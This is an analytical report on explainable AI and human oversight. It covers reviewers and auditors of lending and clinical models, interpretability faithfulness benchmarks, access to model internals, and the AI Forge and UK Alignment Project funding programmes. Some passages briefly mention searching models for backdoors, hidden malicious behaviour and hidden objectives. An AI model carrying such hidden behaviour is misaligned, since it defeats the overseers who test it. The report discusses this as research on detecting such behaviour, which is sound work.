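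A real lender is unlikely to give its model a column for gender, so the warning signs will usually be less obvious. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* recommends checking whether features such as age or race have disproportionate importance across the whole model, and also measuring directly how the model treats each group. The direct measurement is essential because a model can disadvantage a group through other inputs. FinRegLab found that removing the inputs that contributed most to a gap between groups did little to close it. The checklist also warns that the same features may dominate a model's correct and incorrect predictions, in which case a list of important features won't explain its errors.

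Auditors also have to test the explanations across groups. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined software that rates surgeons' skill and explains its ratings. At one hospital, the explanations were more reliable for one group of surgeons than for another (scores of 0.54 and 0.47). At a second hospital there was no difference, and at a third the explanations were more reliable for the second group (0.58 and 0.63). An auditor who tested the explanations only at the first hospital would have learned little about their reliability at the other two.

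In an audit, explanations are most useful for suggesting what to test. An auditor has time to follow up a clue and, unlike the loan officer, can check it against the outcomes of many cases. Evidence that explanations don't help reviewers is therefore a poor guide to how useful explanations are to auditors.

### Contesting a decision about oneself

In all the experiments above, participants judged a case, an answer or another person. None tested whether an explanation helps people contest a decision about themselves, so the argument here rests more on reasoning than on trials.

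A refused applicant has much more to gain from finding an error than a loan officer does, and already knows facts that the officer would have to look up. If people check decisions when the benefit outweighs the effort, both differences should make explanations more useful to the applicant. If the refusal letter lists two missed payments and one of them was the bank's mistake, the applicant may recognise it at once. Without reasons in the letter, the applicant would have to guess which entry to question. The reasons have to be faithful to the model, though, because the applicant can't run it to check them.

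Explanations are much less useful for challenging a bad rule, because showing that a rule is bad takes evidence about other people's applications. If a language model's reasons can persuade reviewers to accept wrong recommendations, a well-written letter giving such reasons might also discourage applicants from making justified complaints.

### Do explanations make anyone accountable?

There is a case for requiring explanations even if they don't help loan officers catch more errors. An organisation is accountable if others can demand its reasons, test them and impose consequences. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team, whose results were discouraging, still accepts that policymakers may want to see inside a model that judges use, to make sure that it doesn't rely on race or a proxy for it. Damen, Wiersma and their colleagues at the consultancy Protiviti argue in *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance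 audits* that explanation tools can help internal auditors trace AI decisions and intervene in them.

Critics can reply that stating a reason doesn't increase accountability unless someone tests the reason. A lender could send out 10,000 fluent letters explaining its decisions and keep copies of them all without ever checking one against its model.

This objection is right about the letters but does not show that the lender should stop sending them. If a lender writes that it refused an applicant because of missed payments, a court or regulator can find that statement false, which it could not do if the lender had given no reason. Requiring an explanation is therefore valuable mainly when a court or regulator also has the power to check it.

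### Would testing protect people better?

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London compared medical AI with drugs such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone understood how it worked. He argued that evidence of a system's accuracy and reliability should matter more than an explanation of how it works. Ghassemi and colleagues took a similar view in 2021. They thought existing explanation methods were unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients, partly because a highlighted area on a scan shows which region influenced the model's output but not what in that region mattered. They recommended thorough validation, including tests on data from outside the institution that developed the model, and warned against making explainability a condition of clinical use.

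Jabbour's results support them on the reviewer's task. Comparing the biased model's accuracy in patients over and under 80 would probably have exposed a fault that explanations did not help clinicians overcome. Such a test also protects every patient, while a clinician has to notice the fault with each new patient.

Testers must know which comparison to make. Suppose a model is right for 60 per cent of a group that makes up 2 per cent of patients, and for 95.7 per cent of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 95 per cent, which would reassure anyone who didn't examine that group separately. An image that highlights a patient's bones might prompt testers to make this comparison. They would still need validation to measure how much harm the fault does, because the image doesn't show that.

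The comparison with aspirin also fits patients better than loan applicants. A patient and doctor both want the patient to get well, and the patient can usually stop taking the drug. A refused applicant did not choose the model, and their interests may conflict with the lender's. Even if the model is right 99 times in 100, that accuracy does not help the hundredth applicant find out that the bank recorded a payment wrongly.

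### Who takes the blame?

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that require human oversight and argued in 2022 that people are generally unable to do what such policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can therefore make a faulty system look acceptable, and it shifts responsibility from the agency that chose the system to the employee who approved its output. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

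The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports much of this. Professionals in the experiment did not stop a discriminatory AI even after a warning. In interviews, they asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on the outcomes of their decisions, and they put their employer's interests ahead of their own views of fairness. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary by the same centre, concludes that individual oversight is insufficient and that organisations should continuously monitor the outcomes of decisions made with AI.

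But even when the AI's output clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They also overrode the fair AI to choose people they preferred. Part of the problem was that they used their discretion badly, and giving them more of it would not have helped.

Defenders of human oversight can also cite the maze experiments, in which people caught more errors when checking took little effort and accuracy was rewarded. A lender could therefore give officers fewer cases, warnings about unusual applications and quick access to payment records. These changes answer Green only if the lender then measures whether its officers catch more errors, which is close to what he asks for. Otherwise, an officer who reviews 200 files a day and can override the model will still take the blame for faults that nobody could have found in the time available.

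### Disagreements about facts and about purpose

Some of this dispute is factual, and researchers could test whether trained officers with enough time catch more errors when they have explanations, and how often explanations lead auditors to faults that outcome tests missed. Evidence that explanations help in either case should change the minds of people who now prefer validation alone.

Experiments cannot settle other disagreements, which are about what explanations are for. If researchers proved that explanations never help a reviewer catch a mistake, people who value them only for safety would drop the requirement and spend the money on testing, but people who think a lender owes its applicants reasons would keep it, because those reasons are for the applicant. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against treating a reviewer with an explanation as a sufficient safeguard under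 the AI Act's oversight rules, but they hardly weaken the case for the applicant's right to an explanation under the GDPR.

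## Which research gaps remain, and how is AI Forge meant to fill them?

Researchers have no accepted way to tell whether an explanation of a large model is faithful. Most can't look inside the leading models, and few have tested explanations on people making or contesting real decisions. AI Forge, a US research programme that DARPA and the NSF launched in June 2026, partly addresses the first two problems but offers much less on the third.

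### Checking an explanation without an answer key

Anyone can check an explanation of the lender's score against the formula itself, but a neural network has no known correct explanation to check against. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review, Sharkey and colleagues divide the work of interpreting a network into breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the description. They warn that researchers often treat a description as a conclusion when it is still a hypothesis. The pattern in the BERT neuron disappeared on a second dataset, which shows why descriptions need testing.

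Researchers can test an explanation method on a model whose mechanism they already know. For example, they can set a small network's weights by hand so that it rejects any applicant with two missed payments, then check whether the method finds that rule. But a hand-built network may be tidier than a trained one, so a method that works on the hand-built network won't necessarily work on a trained one.

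Researchers can also interfere with an ordinary trained model and see whether the explanation predicted the result. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, mostly does this. It covers four tasks, including arithmetic and completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In one part of the benchmark, a method must find the circuit for a task, meaning the small set of connections in the model that does the work. The researchers leave the circuit alone, replace the activity everywhere else with activity from an altered prompt, and calculate

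faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer, M is the whole model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit replaced, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. Suppose the model prefers "Mary" to "John" by 5 points when it is whole and by 1 point when everything is replaced. If a circuit with 5 per cent of the connections gives 4.2 points, its faithfulness is (4.2 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.8. Mueller and colleagues repeat the calculation at several circuit sizes, so a method does better if it reaches high faithfulness with few connections.

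Two quite different circuits can both score 0.8, so the score can't be used to choose between them. It also depends on which altered prompt is used, much as SHAP's shares depend on what replaces a missing input. The score is an average over many prompts, so it can hide a rare case in which the circuit does something else.

The other part of the benchmark is closer to what people usually mean by an explanation. A method must find where the model stores a quantity, such as the digit carried in an addition. The researchers then change that quantity and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Methods that learned from labelled examples of the quantity did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons, which fits other researchers' disappointing results. The largest model in the benchmark has 8 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as GPT-3, so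 the rankings may not hold for the models companies now sell.

An accepted measure would have to give high scores to correct explanations and low scores to wrong ones. To test this, a referee could take models with planted mechanisms, mix 100 true explanations of them with 100 plausible false ones, and check whether the measure separates the two. The measure would then have to work on models without planted mechanisms, where high-scoring explanations should let people predict the effects of a new kind of change to the model, one that neither the method nor the measure had used. Sharkey and colleagues also want interpretability methods to compete with simpler ones on practical tasks. That check is useful, but it doesn't test faithfulness, since an unfaithful tool can still help an engineer.

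### Seeing inside the leading models

The National Deep Inference Fabric, a service led by Northeastern University with $9 million from the NSF, gives researchers access to the internals of large open-weight models. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which internal activity to record or change. The service runs it on a shared copy of the model and sends back the results. The Fabric has hosted the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, far more than an ordinary university computer can hold in memory.

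This removes much of the cost of studying a large model, but it doesn't give researchers access to closed models, because the Fabric can only run models whose weights it has. A company could offer a similar service for its closed model, letting outsiders experiment on it without downloading it. The company would probably want to limit how much of the model's recorded activity they could take away, in case they used it to copy the model.

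The US government already has early access to some closed models. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share unreleased models with CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, according to Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes President Trump's order that agencies stop using the term "artificial intelligence", which is apparently why CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

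These agreements are about what models can do. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre's focus as demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. An evaluator might find that a model completes a simulated attack in 30 of 100 attempts. That result is useful before the model's release, but it doesn't require the company to explain why the other 70 attempts failed or to give reasons for any output. The agreements are also voluntary, and they don't help a university that wants to repeat the test. Gold quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, as saying that CAISI has far fewer staff and much less computing power than the companies.

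NIST also asks the centre to look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems. Ordinary tests can miss such behaviour, so the centre has its own reason to want interpretability tools.

The gap in access would be closed, or nearly closed, if an outside team could repeat one of a developer's own experiments on a leading closed model and publish the result without the company's approval. Anthropic's search for a hidden objective would be a good experiment to repeat. The number of researchers with accounts on a shared computer is a poor measure of access, since an account may give them only a chat window.

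### Why so few tests involve real decisions

Most experiments on explanations use online workers, invented cases and a single session. Jabbour's trial improved on this by testing clinicians, but it still used written cases, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

Suppose loan officers catch 30 per cent of errors without explanations, and researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement to 40 per cent. They need about 356 faulty files in each group, by the standard formula. If one file in 20 is faulty, each group has to review 7,120 files, and somebody has to establish independently which ones are faulty. The researchers could save time by planting errors, but officers who find a mistake in every third file will soon become more watchful than they are in ordinary work. The real trial would also have to be larger, because the formula assumes that decisions are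 independent, and one careless officer can miss errors in many files.

Testing whether explanations help people contest decisions could be easier. A lender could send 5,000 refused applicants its usual notice, send another 5,000 a notice that also shows the recorded value of each decisive input, such as "two missed payments, in March and June", and count how many people in each group get an error corrected. If 50 did in the first group and 75 in the second, the difference would be about 2.2 times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. The lender wouldn't need to know in advance which files were wrong. Lenders already send refusal notices, but nobody seems to have published such a trial.

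Convincing evidence about reviewers would come from several months of their ordinary work. It would include both the errors officers caught and the correct decisions they overturned, and a second lender would find similar results.

### How AI Forge works

In its 2025 Action Plan, the White House asked for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability. In January 2026, eight leading AI companies met AI chiefs from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies at a workshop and agreed with them on a list of research problems, according to DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's guide for university teams. The guide doesn't name the companies. It lists 15 challenges in three areas: interpretability, control (techniques for making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and adversarial robustness (the ability to keep working under deliberate attack).

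DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff. IFP makes a similar argument about the direction of private research. DARPA's argument fits some of the challenges better than others; for example, a company that sells AI agents has strong commercial reasons to find out why they fail.

Riverside Research, a non-profit organisation, administers the programme. It invites universities to submit short proposals and passes them to a Governing Council, which chooses teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day and then picks the winners. Each winning team signs a subcontract, works for 12 months and demonstrates its results to the council. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page by the company that runs the programme's website, lists the government sponsors as DARPA, the NSF, CAISI, and military and intelligence bodies such as the Navy and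 Cyber Command. A university may submit only one proposal per cycle, on one challenge, so a university with several strong interpretability groups has to choose one of them, or choose a different challenge instead.

*AI Forge Program* (2026), in which DARPA first asked universities about their capabilities, describes projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, with several awards expected each year. The first cycle capped each project at $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads but not cloud computing. The total budget is less certain. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age* reprints a Pentagon announcement that lists "$40 million" beside AI Forge without specifying a period. If all of it went to projects at the cap, it would pay for 26. An even split between the three areas would give interpretability eight or nine projects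 and about $13 million, less than a fifth of what DARPA planned to spend on its earlier XAI programme over four years.

DARPA received nearly 130 replies to its June request. In late August, GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. GovSignals' *AI Forge* confirms that the first cycle has closed, but DARPA still listed no awards in late October. Only the program's design can be judged so far, because there are no findings yet.

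The licensing terms are a strength of that design because they make it much less likely that one company will pay for a method and keep it secret. GovSignals reports that teams should release their work under a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and change the software, including commercially. DARPA had already told universities that couldn't accept sharing not to reply. The protection is incomplete, because a team may build on older software under stricter terms if it discloses this, and others may then be unable to use the result.

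### What the five interpretability challenges ask for

| Challenge in the June guide | Measuring faithfulness | Access to models | Tests with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the internal causes of behaviour, at scale | Central | Needs internals | Not required |
| 2. Trace failures that follow many steps | Partly, through testable causes | Works without internals | Not required |
| 3. Generate explanations automatically | Central, since each one needs checking | Depends on the method | Implied, since explanations must suit each user's role |
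| 4. Explain why an agent took a series of actions | Partly | Probably needs some internals | Not required |
| 5. Evaluate AI systems that do science | Only indirectly | Depends on the method | Expert judgements, but not tests of explanations |

The first challenge most closely matches the missing measure of faithfulness. DARPA wants researchers to show which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how those mechanisms will behave under stress. The second requirement is demanding. Lindsey and colleagues showed that their "Texas" features affected the answer "Austin", but to meet DARPA's standard they would also have to predict when the model would stop using those features.

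Teams can attempt the second challenge without seeing inside a model. Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI agent that takes 40 steps to process a claim and ends by wrongly stopping a payment. The agency has recorded every step, so an investigator can restart the agent from its state after step 20 and let it finish. If it wrongly stops the payment in most runs, the fault was probably present by step 20, and if it usually gets the claim right, the fault came later. The investigator can keep halving the range this way and would need about six restart points. Because the agent's choices vary, the investigator might run it 20 times from each point, for a total of about 120 runs. The search could end at step 6, where the agent read monthly earnings as weekly.

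This works when one mistake decides the outcome. If ten small misreadings each made the failure slightly more likely, the failure rate would climb gradually along the record and no single step would be the cause. DARPA mentions such gradual drift among the failures it wants teams to explain, and existing methods are probably least useful for explaining it.

DARPA warns against "fluent but unfaithful narratives" in automated explanations and asks for continuous verification. That verification requires a way to measure faithfulness, so this challenge depends on progress with the first. A team that starts both challenges in the same year will have to check its explanations with today's imperfect measures.

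The challenge on science is about how people can tell whether an AI system's results are correct when they have less expertise than the system. This somewhat resembles judging an explanation without an answer key, but it has little to do with explanation itself, since a mathematician can verify a proof without knowing how the model found it.

### Does the programme open the closed models?

DARPA promises university teams access to "frontier-scale compute and models", which could mean several kinds of access. With the ordinary paid service, a team can send prompts and read answers, which would be enough for the benefits investigation. To search for a circuit, the team would have to record and change the model's internal activity.

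The first cycle provides cloud access, and GovSignals tells applicants to estimate the computing or "model credits" they need. Companies usually sell credits for a model's answers, not for access to its internals. Neither GovSignals nor DARPA specifies whether teams may examine a closed model's internals, and the companies have not publicly committed to allowing it through AI Forge. Without that permission, teams working on the first challenge would have to use open-weight models, which they could already do through the Fabric.

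The companies' role also needs watching. They helped to choose the problems, and DARPA planned to let their national security representatives see the universities' replies once they joined the forum. Their knowledge should make the projects more realistic, but a company might be reluctant to help a team whose most likely finding is that the company's explanations are wrong. Written terms that let the team publish such a finding would be more useful than a general promise of partnership.

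### The second list of challenges

DARPA planned to revise the list every six months. The second version, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has nine challenges instead of 15. It adds a fourth area, AI assurance, which takes over the evaluation of AI science. Interpretability keeps two challenges, "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability".

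The new list is more focused, and both challenges have outcomes that researchers can test. A method for predicting failure, for example, should raise an alarm before the failure happens and seldom raise one otherwise. The headings no longer mention explanations that suit different users, though the detailed text may. If it doesn't, the second cycle will include even less work than the first on whether people understand an explanation.

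DARPA's earlier programme made user studies a central part of every team's work. In its June guide for AI Forge, DARPA asks for "mission-relevant benchmarks" for interpretability but doesn't require any experiments with the people who would use the tools. This is AI Forge's most serious omission, because explanations have often made people follow wrong advice.

### Lending, benefits and medicine

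Erwin Gianchandani of the NSF predicted that AI Forge would benefit national security "and, ultimately, all Americans". A method that works on a language model should work no matter who uses the model, and the open licences would let a bank or hospital adopt it. Tools for tracing the failures of agents seem especially easy to transfer to civilian use. Neither a benefits agency nor a military command can see the weights of an agent it buys from a vendor, and both may have to account for what the agent did.

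Defence and lending differ in who receives the explanation. The users in DARPA's guide are operators, auditors and the officials who certify systems. A loan officer resembles an operator, and a bank regulator resembles an auditor, but the guide has no equivalent of the refused applicant. A lender must give that applicant specific reasons in plain language and within a deadline, requirements that a defence sponsor has no need to test.

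AI Forge also concentrates on the most advanced models, while many lenders use scoring models with a fixed list of inputs. Those lenders would gain more from cheaper work, such as repeating FinRegLab's tests on models with known formulas. Even with a perfect tool for finding circuits in a language model, a lender would have to decide whether to compare a refused applicant with the average applicant or with people who only just passed.

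For hospitals, the more useful results may come from AI Forge's work on control. DARPA wants models that detect the limits of their own competence and request human help when the stakes are high. NIST asks for the same ability in its Knowledge Limits principle, and it would be useful in a model that reads chest X-rays. DARPA also wants tests that estimate the risk of rare but catastrophic failures, which is hard to do by counting failures alone. A system that makes no serious mistake in 3,000 independent tests could still have a true rate of about one in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A hospital would have to repeat such tests on its own patients, because a low failure rate on military data may not hold for them.

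The programme should therefore help civilian users most with language models and agents, mainly by giving their engineers and auditors better tools. It is a poor substitute for research a financial regulator or health agency would sponsor.

### Is a year long enough?

A year is short for basic research. A doctorate usually takes several years, and a team that has to recruit a researcher after the award could lose a quarter of its time. DARPA's earlier programme gave its teams about four years, with 18 months to try out ideas before the main evaluation. AI Forge also revises its list of challenges every six months, so the list could change between a project's application and its completion.

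Money is less of a constraint. If a university adds 60 per cent to its direct costs for overheads, a $1.5 million budget leaves about $940,000 for salaries, tuition and travel, which is enough for a small existing team. This favours universities with people and contracts in place. DARPA asked applicants whether they had ever completed a government subcontract within 30 days.

Some of the missing work would fit into a year. A team could build a set of models with planted mechanisms, add false explanations, and publish how well existing methods score on the set. It could also repeat an earlier experiment on a larger model. These are good uses of AI Forge's money because other researchers can use the results, even if the team never wins another award. A team is much less likely to develop a new theory of what makes an explanation faithful within a year, and one that must demonstrate a result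 after 12 months may prefer a problem it has nearly solved.

Trials with professionals fall in between. Designing the trial and getting ethical approval could take months, and recruiting a bank or hospital could take longer. A team could run a modest trial in a year if its partner had already agreed to take part, but it couldn't learn whether the officers still read the explanations two years later.

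Short projects do have an advantage in a field that changes this quickly. A four-year plan written in 2022 would have missed most of today's reasoning models and agents. The best arrangement would probably be one-year projects with renewals for teams whose results held up. GovSignals describes how unsuccessful teams can apply again but not how a successful project could continue.

### Britain's Alignment Project

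The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with an initial £15 million. It funds research on making AI systems act as people intend, with grants of up to £1 million and cloud computing from Amazon Web Services. Its subjects include interpretability, mathematical theory and the psychology of human oversight. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, and the institute had announced its first 60 grants, to teams in eight countries. Those grants came nearly seven months after the launch, so AI Forge's lack of listed awards after less than five months isn't a sign of unusual delay.

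The British programme draws on a wider pool of researchers than AI Forge, which accepts proposals only from US universities and military academies. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead an AI Forge project. Other foreign researchers can take part with approval, and companies can join as partners, but a non-profit laboratory can't apply by itself. These limits make sense for work close to military operations, but less sense for a public benchmark that anyone will be able to download.

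AI Forge is better connected to the people who will use its results, because the agencies that chose the problems also watch the final demonstrations. The Alignment Project has more room for theory that may not produce useful results soon, which suits the search for a measure of faithfulness. Neither programme requires companies to give the researchers it funds access to their closed models, and neither was designed to find out whether a refusal letter helps an applicant correct a mistake. A lender and a financial regulator could run a trial to test this without waiting for either programme.
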